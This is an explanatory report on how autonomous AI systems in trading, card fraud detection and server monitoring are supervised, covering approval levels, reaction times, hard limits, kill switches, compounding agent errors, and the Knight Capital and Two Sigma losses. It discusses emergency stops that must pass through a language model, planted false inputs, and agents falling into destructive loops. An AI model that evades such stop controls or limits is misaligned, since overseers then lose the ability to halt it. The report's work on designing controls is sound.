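# Autonomous AI in trading, fraud detection and operational monitoring: the risks of minimal supervision

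## What are real-time AI decisions, and how can they be supervised?

A real-time AI decision is one that a computer system makes and carries out on incoming data before a person reviews it. Banks, brokers and the operators of large computer systems have automated decisions for decades, mostly with programmed rules, because the data arrive faster than staff can read them. More recently, firms and their customers have begun connecting large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the same accounts and machines. Supervising any of these systems means deciding its autonomy, which is how far it may act without a person approving the action first.

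A bank's trading program, for example, receives a stream of market prices and a record of the bank's holdings, and sends an exchange an order to buy shares. A trader watching the program can switch it off, or can cancel the order until another firm accepts the price. After that, the trade normally stands.

When a card payment is made, the bank's system can decline it based on the amount, the shop, the location and the card's recent history. Nobody at the bank reviews the decision while the customer is at the till. A fraud analyst or call-centre employee can change the outcome, but they usually hear about the case because the customer complains.

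In a data centre, monitoring software collects measurements from a server, such as memory use, error counts and response times, and restarts the server when it stops responding. The engineer on call can suspend automatic restarts, but may learn of a restart only from an alert sent afterwards.

In each case, someone can override the system, meaning they can reverse, block or replace its decision. How useful this is depends partly on latency, the delay between the data arriving and the system acting. The trader has some time, perhaps very little, to stop the order, while the fraud analyst and the engineer mostly repair the effects of actions already taken.

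### Rules, scores and agents

The term "AI" covers software that behaves in very different ways. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, for which a programmer writes a condition and an action, such as "decline any payment from a card that its owner has reported stolen". The same input always produces the same result, and a supervisor can read the rule before it goes live.

A statistical model produces a score instead. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), developers show the model past transactions whose outcomes they know, and the model adjusts its internal parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. For a new payment, it might then return a fraud probability of 0.93. A fixed rule turns that score into an action, such as declining every payment above 0.9, a threshold chosen by a person. Supervisors cannot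 read such a model as they would read a rule, but they can test it on past cases and count its mistakes.

An AI agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It splits the goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases or other programs, and revises its plan based on the results. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, stresses that agents can do this without predefined rules. An agent assigned to keep a website running might read the error logs, conclude that last night's software update caused the fault, and undo the update, although nobody wrote an instruction linking those steps. This makes agents useful for unfamiliar problems, but it also means that a supervisor cannot list in advance everything an agent might do, and that its good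 record on past tasks is a less reliable guide to how it will handle the next one.

In wholesale trading, where banks and large investors deal with one another, rule-based code still sends the orders and statistical models supply many of the forecasts. The Financial Markets Standards Board's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry body, found that firms most often use AI in small modules inside larger trading systems. In one example, a program spreads a large order over the day to trade close to the average market price, which is weighted towards busier periods. AI models forecast prices and volumes, while conventional code splits the order, sets the timing and sends out the pieces. Some firms give AI a more direct role in trading, such as choosing which exchange an order goes to.

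Separate checks cover an order's price, its size and the firm's total position before the order is sent. Each is a hard limit, a fixed bound that ordinary code enforces outside the AI model and that the model cannot change. As far as the Financial Markets Standards Board understands, generative AI, which includes language models, is not trading directly in these markets. The currency dealer in its worked example uses language models to process news and central-bank documents, but keeps their output several steps away from any quote or order because the models are too slow.

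Card fraud detection relies mainly on scores from statistical models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls such models classical machine learning and lists fraud scoring among their common applications. About 57% of the financial firms in its survey reported using AI for fraud detection, at least in a pilot. Full deployment was relatively common only in fraud detection and software development. Agents are also beginning to appear in fraud work. Ruppert describes agents that analyse data, run routine detection work and escalate cases faster, which sounds more like the casework around a score than the split-second decision to accept or decline a payment.

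The evidence is thinnest for restarting servers. Fixed rules trigger most restarts, typically after a server fails several health checks in a row, while statistical models help to flag unusual measurements. Ruppert mentions infrastructure management only as one task of software-development agents. The Cambridge survey's list of uses has no entry for keeping computer systems running, so its figures offer little guidance on how often an agent may restart a machine on its own.

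### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, nobody approves the action or watches closely enough to intervene, and people find out what happened later from records, complaints or losses.

The Financial Markets Standards Board writes that trading systems do not operate with full autonomy, but it also notes that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Under these definitions, the arrangement it describes is a human on the loop, with hard limits between the model and the market, and a trader does not have to approve every order. Declining a card is closer to full autonomy at the moment of decision, though the customer can appeal afterwards. The server restart may change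 category depending on whether the engineer is at a screen or asleep.

A single payment product can combine every kind of software and every level of supervision described so far. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, an American online broker, announced that customers could let AI agents shop with its credit card. In the company's own example, reported by Fortune (2026), a sneaker collector tells an agent to buy a new release in the right size whenever the price falls below $300. According to FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*, the customer connects the agent to a separate virtual card, sets a spending limit that the agent cannot change, and chooses whether to require manual approval. Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card* also lists fraud detection, live monitoring of activity and the ability to disable the card immediately.

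Suppose the shoes drop to $290. The language-model agent finds the listing and judges whether it is the right shoe in the right size. A fixed rule checks the price against the remaining spending limit. If Robinhood's fraud detection resembles that of most banks, a statistical model also scores the payment. With manual approval on, the customer must approve the purchase and is in the loop. With approval off, a customer who follows the activity on a phone is on the loop and can disable the card before the agent buys anything else. If the customer is asleep when the price drops, the agent buys with full autonomy, up to the limit. If the shoes cost more than the limit allows, the rule can refuse the payment under any of these settings without human input.

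So the level of supervision can vary by decision and by moment, and calling a whole product "supervised" is not very informative. Regulators have also started to distinguish between actions within a product. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, proposes human approval for high-risk actions. TechCentral (2026) gives the example of financial transactions above a set threshold. Below that threshold, an agent could proceed alone.

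### Four properties that separate the cases

How much supervision a decision needs depends more on four properties of the decision than on how sophisticated the software is. The first is speed, which determines how long a person has to step in. The second is how far someone can undo the action, and at what cost. The third is the size of the possible loss, including repeated losses, since the same fault may affect thousands of payments. The fourth is how soon an error becomes visible, which may be at once or only after weeks.

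| | Order to an exchange | Declined card payment | Server restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often a fraction of a second | The few seconds of a checkout | Seconds to minutes |
| Reversibility | A trader can cancel an open order; after the trade, the firm must sell again at the new price | The bank can lift the block, but the shop may have lost the sale | The server usually comes back; unsaved work may not |
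| Possible loss | As large as the position limits allow, and larger if they fail | Small for one customer, large across many | Anything from nothing to an outage of the whole service |
| Visibility of an error | Minutes for a runaway position, far longer for a poor strategy | Immediate for the customer; the bank may never hear of it | Immediate if the service stops, late if the restart hides the underlying fault |

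The card payment shows why the last property needs separate treatment. A bank that lets a fraudulent payment through normally finds out when the cardholder reads the statement. With a false positive, here a legitimate payment that the system wrongly flags as fraud, the customer may just pay with another card. The bank may then never find out about the mistake, and its records will count the flag as correct.

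The properties also multiply one another. If a system makes *r* wrong decisions an hour, each costs *c* on average, and nobody notices for *t* hours, the loss before anyone can respond is

loss = *r* × *c* × *t*.

Suppose a faulty fraud model wrongly declines 50 payments an hour, each worth $80 to the shop, and the bank takes three days to notice. The shops lose 50 × 80 × 72, or $288,000 in sales, even though each error is small. A hard limit on the size of each action lowers *c*, and better monitoring lowers *t*. Approval by a person would lower *r* if the person catches the errors, but the delay would be impractical for most card payments. The formula can underestimate losses because it treats every error as separate, whereas in a falling market or a network of connected servers one wrong action can cause the next.

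### How widely firms used agents in 2026

The most cited adoption figure comes from the same Cambridge survey, in which 52% of 352 financial firms reported active use of agentic AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected the answers between October 2025 and January 2026. Of all the firms, 23% (82 firms) had moved to wider deployment and 29% were still running pilots. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "already experimenting", which is probably the fairer phrase. The Centre also cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which a similar share of institutions, 21%, had put agents into production, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer.

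Participation was voluntary and firms assessed themselves, so enthusiasts may have answered more often than others. The sample also leans towards small companies. More than a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees and only 19 had more than 50,000, so the survey includes few of the institutions whose errors could do the most damage.

More fundamentally, the survey measures how far firms have adopted agents, not how much authority they give them. An agent that drafts a memo for a compliance officer counts towards the 52% just as one that moves money does. A firm can report wide deployment while staff approve every action, and a small pilot can run without any approval. Readers also can't combine the 52% with the 57% for fraud detection, because a firm may use agents to answer customers' questions and an older statistical model to score payments. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative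 Finance itself observes that firms have concentrated AI in functions where the risk of error is limited, with four of the five most common uses in the back office.

The Financial Markets Standards Board's review comes closer to the question of authority because it examines what AI does inside a trading system and which controls surround it. It found no full autonomy, which is consistent with the Bank of England's judgement that firms still make limited use of agents in systemically important functions. But the review is based on discussions with practitioners at the Board's member firms, who have reason to present their controls as adequate, and it does not count systems or trades. It also covers only wholesale markets and appeared in February 2026, three months before Robinhood opened its platform to agents.

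Retail customers have handed over authority more openly. The Information reports that Robinhood lets them connect an outside agent to a dedicated brokerage account, where it can carry out a trading strategy without a human approving each transaction. The agent can spend only the money the customer has deposited in that account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that every trade triggers a notification and that the customer can disconnect the agent at any time, so the customer acts as a human on the loop if they read the notifications. Pulse 2.0 points out that Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents and leaves the monitoring to customers.

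By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, give a second-hand figure, attributed to Robinhood, of more than 150,000 by September. Assuming one account per customer, that would be roughly half of one per cent of the 28.7 million funded customers reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*.

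An open account is also weak evidence of trading, since it may hold twenty dollars or stand idle, and its owner may want only advice. The chief executive of ThinkMarkets, a broker with a similar service, told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that most customers use the service for analysis and research, although the volume of trades it generates has begun to rise. Better evidence would start with answers to the questions that Carolan, a lawyer who advises trading firms, takes from a proposed "know your agent" framework, such as what the agent has permission to do and what records exist of its actions. For real-time decisions, it would also help to know how much money an agent can commit before a person must approve, and how often anyone has stopped an agent.

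## How much time does a person have to intervene?

A person can stop an automated system only if they have time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act. They often have far too little time to do this for a single decision, although the amount varies widely between uses.

High-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast programs to profit from brief price differences, leaves a person the least time to intervene. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to cancel an order. Programs raced for the same opportunity about once a minute in each of the 100 largest stocks. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Some of the losers were trying to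 cancel an offer before another firm accepted it, so even a computer can be too late to withdraw an order. The average race was worth only about £2, less than it would cost to have a person review it. The fastest of these systems run fixed logic on specialised hardware, without a language model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips, reports a record of 13.9 nanoseconds from the last piece of market data to the start of the order.

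Card payments allow more time, but still too little for a person to review them before approval. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical model that scores card payments for Ant International, a payments company. The whole check, from retrieving the customer's history to the final decision, must finish within 250 milliseconds, of which the model takes 47 on average. Mastercard advertises an average of 100 to 120 milliseconds for its risk service. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of retail payment systems, the bank that issued the card answers within seconds, but the banks usually settle a day or two later. Even after that, the issuing bank can reclaim the money in cases such as fraud or non-delivery. Staff therefore have days to correct a payment that the system wrongly approved.

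Instant bank transfers remove much of that second chance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the recipient's bank to make the money available within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers receive these transfers since January 2025 and send them since October 2025.

Language models are slow by the standards of trading and card scoring. *GuardSec* (2026) describes a fraud-checking website for African users whose assistant calls a language model once per question. In live use, half the replies arrived within 0.61 seconds, but one in a hundred took 3.84 seconds or more. Agents that make many calls can take minutes. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language-model agents play the analysts, traders and risk managers of an investment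 firm. Even in its fastest configuration, the median decision took more than 240 seconds.

| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trading hardware responds to market data | 13.9 nanoseconds (record) | *Exstill* |
| Winner's lead in a high-frequency trading race | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Automated risk check on a card payment | Up to 250 milliseconds | Han and colleagues |
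| Card issuer approves or declines | Seconds | *SoK* |
| Instant transfer in euros | At most 10 seconds | European Union |
| One reply from a language model | 0.61 seconds (median), 3.84 or more for the slowest 1% | *GuardSec* |
| Decision by a team of language-model agents | More than 240 seconds | Wang and Saxena |
| A person notices, understands and acts | 180 seconds | Assumption for the example below |
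| Computer outage | Minutes to hours | Assumption; depends on the fault |

The times in the last two rows are assumptions because they depend heavily on the fault and on who is on duty. A trader watching the right screen may react in seconds, while an engineer woken by an alert may need several minutes just to log in.

There is some evidence that ten seconds is too short for a human check. Many European banks used to check the payer and recipient of every transfer against sanctions lists, usually with fixed rules for matching names. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them innocent. According to the European Union's regulation, banks could not verify flagged instant transfers within the ten-second limit, and so rejected them. For asset freezes, the law now requires banks to check their own customers at least once a day instead of screening each instant transfer, so staff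 can investigate a possible match without delaying a payment.

### The loss before a fault stops

A fault keeps causing losses until a person or a program stops it. If it loses *r* dollars a second, the total loss is

*L* = *r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop).

Here *r* is an amount of money per second, so it already combines the number of wrong decisions with the cost of each.

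Suppose a trading program starts sending 50 wrong orders a second and each one loses $20, so the firm loses $1,000 a second. A trader takes 60 seconds to notice, 90 seconds to conclude that the program is at fault, and 30 seconds to shut it down. By then the firm has lost $180,000. An automatic limit that halts the program after half a second would hold the loss to $500.

Splitting the time into three parts also shows what each safeguard can achieve. A kill switch, a control that halts the system, shortens only the last part. Even if it worked instantly, it would save the firm just $30,000. An alarm that detected the fault after one second would save $59,000. The automatic limit saves far more because it also removes the 90 seconds of deciding, since someone made that decision in advance when they set the limit. The drawback is that the limit may occasionally halt a program that is working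 properly on an unusual day.

The calculation can underestimate the loss because it assumes a constant rate. If the loss per second doubled every minute, the same three minutes would cost about $606,000. Stopping the orders also leaves the firm holding whatever the program has already bought. The trader may need longer than three minutes, too. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty rule-based system in 2012.

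### When the emergency stop goes through a language model

If a stop command has to pass through a language model, the model's response time adds to the time it takes to stop. An agent might finish its current step before it reads the message "cancel everything" and then need another model call to choose the tool that cancels the orders.

If such an agent supervised the faulty trading program in the example, a single reply at the median speed in *GuardSec* would add about $610 to the loss, and one of the slowest replies would add $3,840 or more. If the agent took as long to decide as TradingAgents, the firm would lose at least $240,000 while waiting for the model, more than it would lose in the full time the trader takes to react.

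The slowest replies matter more than the median, because an emergency stop has to work even in the worst conditions. Agents also make calls one after another. If stopping takes 12 calls, and each has an independent 1% chance of being very slow, the chance of at least one very slow call is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The risk may be higher in a market shock, when many customers are likely to send requests to the same model provider at once.

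Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. In TradingAgents, the risk managers can overrule a dangerous trade, but only by exchanging messages and debating. QuantAgent can raise an alert when prices swing abnormally, but it can't react until several agents respond. A control missing from a paper may still exist in a working product, and none of the seven published codebases can send an order to a broker as released. But people who build trading products copy these designs, so their products may also lack a way to halt trading without waiting for a model.

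Some market shocks end before a slow agent can make many decisions. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a computer-networking company, cost it $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. TradingAgents would make fewer than four decisions in that time.

A faster model would not solve the whole problem, because the model itself may have failed. Its assessment of the situation may be wrong, it may be stuck in a loop, or it may have lost contact with its provider's servers. A switch that cancels orders or cuts off the account without going through the model works in all of these cases.

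### How many decisions people can review

Some decisions can wait for a person, but there may be too many for people to review. Suppose a bank handles 2 million payments a day and its fraud model flags 0.5% of them. Reviewing those 10,000 alerts at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours, which would require about 143 reviewers with seven productive hours a day. Having a person approve every payment at the same pace would require nearly 28,600 reviewers.

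The result depends heavily on the share of payments flagged. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a prototype for detecting money laundering, flagged 98 of 2,000 test payments, or 4.9%. At that rate, the same bank would need 1,400 reviewers, although a small test of a prototype may be a poor guide to a bank's real traffic.

A bank can flag fewer payments, but it will then miss more fraud. Ant International allows its systems to intervene in 0.5% of card payments. Han and colleagues report that in the first stage of a trial on live traffic, the 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest included about 30% of those that later proved to be bad. The 0.5% that an older statistical model rated riskiest included 7%. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that reviewers who saw only the top 0.5% would miss most of the fraud even with the better model.

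Having enough staff for the daily total doesn't guarantee a prompt answer either. If the 143 reviewers work in shifts around the clock, about 42 are at their desks at any moment, and they clear roughly 420 alerts an hour. When 1,000 alerts arrive in a busy hour, nearly 600 are left over, and the last of these waits more than an hour. Hiring more people would shorten the queue, but each review would still take six minutes, 36 times the limit for an instant euro transfer.

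### Does speed justify autonomy?

The general argument for autonomy is that waiting for a person has consequences. While a trader considers whether to approve a hedge, a trade that offsets a possible loss elsewhere, the price keeps moving. While an analyst reads a fraud alert, the thief may receive the money. A website stays down while the engineer gets to a computer. Requiring approval prevents some errors, but it delays every action, including the correct ones.

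Let *p* be the share of the system's actions that are wrong, *q* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *H* the cost of a wrong action and *D* the cost of the delay. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, approval is worthwhile only if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose a bank wants to hedge $10 million of shares while their price is falling by 0.1% a minute. Waiting three minutes for approval costs about $30,000. If one proposed hedge in 100 is wrong and a wrong one costs $100,000, a reviewer who catches every error saves an average of only $1,000 per hedge, and a less attentive reviewer saves less. The bank should therefore let the AI system hedge without approval.

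*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with language models in a simulated market. Faster decisions raised daily returns even when the researchers sped up the model by compressing it, which made it less accurate. Past a certain point, the poorer decisions outweighed the gain from speed. According to *Exstill*, a model with 14 billion parameters took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision in this simulation, so the gains came from differences of a second or less. But the simulation gives slower agents a worse price by design. It shows how to balance speed against accuracy when delay is costly, but gives little evidence of how often delay is costly in practice.

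In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech published by the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden said it would probably be unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Given the numbers above, that seems right, but it doesn't mean that any particular action should go ahead without approval.

When delay costs little, the same inequality favours requiring human approval. Suppose a pension fund's agent proposes moving $10 million from shares to bonds in a routine yearly adjustment. Waiting until the afternoon costs almost nothing on average, so even a saving of $1,000 justifies a short review.

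*LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test of language-model trading agents, suggests that the effect of delay depends on the market. Delaying the agents' decisions reduced performance by 2% on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. In the stock market, a delay of two steps slightly improved returns. The paper concludes that delay systematically harms performance, but its stock-market result doesn't fit this.

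Speed is a particularly weak reason to exempt slow agents from approval. *QuantHarness* (2025) acknowledges that its language-model system for short-term trading can take longer to respond than a one-minute opportunity lasts. The system's predictions were also considerably less accurate over one minute than over periods of 30 minutes to four hours. If an agent takes four minutes to decide, a one-minute human check lengthens the process by a quarter, and an opportunity that lasts four minutes will often last five.

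The check may take much longer than a minute if the person is asleep or has hundreds of other requests to answer. What happens when nobody responds then matters a lot. If no confirmation of an instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to its previous state. Leaving a share purchase unapproved is usually harmless too. But if nobody approves a hedge, the bank remains exposed to the loss, and if nobody approves a restart, the service stays down. The case for letting the system act alone is therefore stronger for hedges and restarts.

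Some deadlines exist only because of how people designed the market. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that high-frequency races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, and that other investors bear the cost. Exchanges could remove the races by handling orders in frequent batches instead of one at a time, which the researchers estimate would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. A few microseconds can be valuable to the firm that wins a race, but that isn't a good reason for the public to accept weaker supervision. Batches might still come too quickly for a person to approve each order, so traders would still supervise programs rather than individual trades.

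Even when a deadline is fixed, a person can make some of the important decisions before the countdown begins. Under European Union rules, the payer's bank must offer to check the recipient's name against the account details before the payer authorises a transfer. It must also let customers set a per-payment or daily limit on instant payments, and refuse any that exceed it. Customers can take as long as they like to choose that limit.

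## How does one fault become a large loss?

A wrong price or a forgotten piece of code usually costs little on its own. It becomes expensive when other parts of the system act on it, especially if they do so thousands of times before anyone notices. Within a single firm, this tends to happen in one of four ways.

### Four routes from fault to loss

In the simplest case, the system accepts a bad input as true. The trading firm Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million this way in October 2011, ten months before its much larger failure. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the American securities regulator, Knight had used test data in a weekend trial of its backup systems. On Monday morning, one desk mistakenly kept using those data to generate automated quotes, the prices at which it offered to buy and sell shares. Knight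 had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. An attacker can also plant false input, which is a particular worry with language models that read the news.

A system can also receive correct data but keep a wrong record of what it has done. If a trading program's record shows no shares when the firm already owns 10,000, the program may buy another 10,000, and the order will look sensible to anyone who checks it against the same record. Language-model agents are prone to this because they often track a task in the same running text they use to carry it out. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which proposes independent audits of that record, reports that agents often fail to update it and that updating it gets harder as the text grows.

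A fault can also cause a large loss by making a program repeat an action without stopping. A program that buys shares in small pieces normally stops when its record shows that the customer's order is complete. If the record never changes, the program keeps buying. Monitoring software that restarts a server after every failed health check can get stuck in a similar way if restarting can't fix the fault. A cap on the number of attempts would stop both programs, provided that separate code counts the attempts.

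A fault can grow when a system learns from the results of its own errors. If a fraud model wrongly blocks honest travellers, and the bank retrains it on records that count these unnoticed false positives as fraud, the next version may block even more of them. Agents can reinforce their errors without any retraining. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how agents reuse flawed intermediate results in later decisions. It also warns that an agent that repeatedly reviews its own work may entrench an early bias instead of removing it.

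### How small error rates compound

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then all *t* steps succeed with probability *p*ᵗ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 50 steps without an error with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, the figure rises to 95%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps *H* that a system can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

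*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*.

A system that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance with about 693. A seemingly trivial improvement in per-step reliability can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that any single error ruins the task, but many errors are harmless, and later steps may correct others. The 40% failure rate in the example is therefore the chance of at least one error, which is a poor guide to how much money the firm will lose.

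The assumption that errors are independent is even less realistic. A faulty fixed rule mishandles every case that matches it, and a statistical model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar customers. When agents work in a chain, one agent's output is the next one's input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in such chains, and the other agents adopted it one after another.

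A language model can also become less accurate after seeing its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models still showed the effect, and telling models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

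"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading models now usually reason this way, so the effect may matter less than it did in 2025. But a firm might turn off the reasoning to get faster decisions, especially in trading, and the problem could then return. The adding task is also much simpler than the work a business would give an agent.

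*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model fell into a destructive loop from which it rarely recovered.

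Clustered errors can make an agent look safer than it is. At a 1% error rate, a 50-step task contains half an error on average. Suppose the errors always come in bursts of ten, with at most one burst per task. Then only 5% of tasks fail, compared with 40% if the errors were independent, but each failed task contains ten errors. A firm that tests the agent on 20 tasks has a 36% chance of seeing no failures.

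Checks between steps can make a long task much more likely to succeed. A check that catches and corrects nine errors in ten would raise the chance of completing 50 steps from 60% to 95%. Taking the majority of three independent answers at each step would instead raise it to 98.5%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a form of voting at every step to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

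Voting works well on a puzzle like this because each step is small and has a correct answer. It is much less useful when the errors share a cause. If all three answers rely on the same wrong price, they will probably agree on the same bad trade. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only slightly on their adding task, possibly because the vote was on the result of a long calculation instead of on each step.

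The way agents are connected also affects how well checks work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams with some form of verification contained errors better than agents that worked separately. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes that study's most striking figures, which show errors growing by a factor of 17.2 among separate agents and 4.4 under a central coordinator. On a simpler measure, the study's teams had error rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so the benefit of a coordinator may be smaller than the first pair of figures suggests.

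A coordinator can also become a weak point, because so much information passes through it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment of 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Chains and hierarchies completed only about 3% of their tasks, while teams without a hierarchy completed 53%, because the correct information could still arrive by another path.

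### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, called SMARS, split customers' orders to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent those to exchanges. It ran on eight servers and followed fixed rules. The SEC traces its failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

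In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, where the flag still switched on Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

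Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for trades that Knight had already completed. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete but did not pass this to the router. Two of the four routes had combined, as a wrong record removed the condition that would have stopped the repetition.

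When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the systems could not match to a customer's order. They couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm's main monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

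The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so incoming orders with the flag now triggered it there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others, which it had sold without owning. It ultimately lost more than $460 million, an average of roughly $170,000 per second. Its trading also moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which affected other firms and investors. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access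 to markets (SEC, 2013).

Knight's router contained no AI. Programmers had written every rule it followed, and investigators could later trace the orders to particular code, so the case is not evidence of how good an AI agent's judgement is. Testing Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, but passing a test gives less assurance about an AI agent than about a program whose rules were written by programmers.

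The lessons about controls apply better to AI agents, because they don't depend on how the software chose its actions. Knight's $2 million limit required a person to notice the breach and respond. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in under a second, so a hard limit that blocked further orders could have prevented nearly all of the loss. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Ordinary code can do a similar check on an AI agent by comparing the number of purchases it makes with what the customer requested.

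The regulator pointed out that Knight's staff also needed clear instructions on when to disconnect the router. They looked for the cause while the losses grew, and made the problem worse. A kill switch would have let them stop the orders first and investigate afterwards. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

### Two Sigma's slow failure

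Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to predict how securities will perform and decide which to trade for its clients. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built some of these models, secretly changed at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that they produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The case concerns alleged tampering by a person, not a fault in a language-model agent.

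Copied forecasts can cause losses even if the original forecasts are good. An investment firm has reason to bet more when several independent models agree. If one model is a copy of another, their agreement adds no evidence, but the firm may still bet more. The regulator alleges that the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, causing at least $165 million of harm to certain clients. Two Sigma repaid them.

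In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Two Sigma itself. According to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of settings for some of the trading models. The SEC said Two Sigma took four years to address these weaknesses. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

The regulator's civil charges against Wu followed on 11 September 2025, along with a criminal indictment. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he changed the models after the firm had approved them and was paid about $23 million for the year as a result. Mint reports that he was paid $2.8 million the year before. These remain allegations, and prosecutors described him as a fugitive. In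 a court filing in December 2023, Wu denied responsibility for the losses, blaming the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and saying that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. In its case against Two Sigma, the regulator also said the controls were poor.

A kill switch would have helped little here because, for most of the 21 months, nobody responsible for stopping the models had a reason to. The models kept producing forecasts, and the orders looked like ordinary trades. Spread evenly over the period, the $165 million comes to about $260,000 a day, roughly what Knight lost in a second and a half. At that rate, stopping the models an hour sooner once Two Sigma knew about the fault would have saved only about $11,000. Stopping all trading earlier on a vague suspicion would also have shut down the sound models, without revealing which ones Wu had changed.

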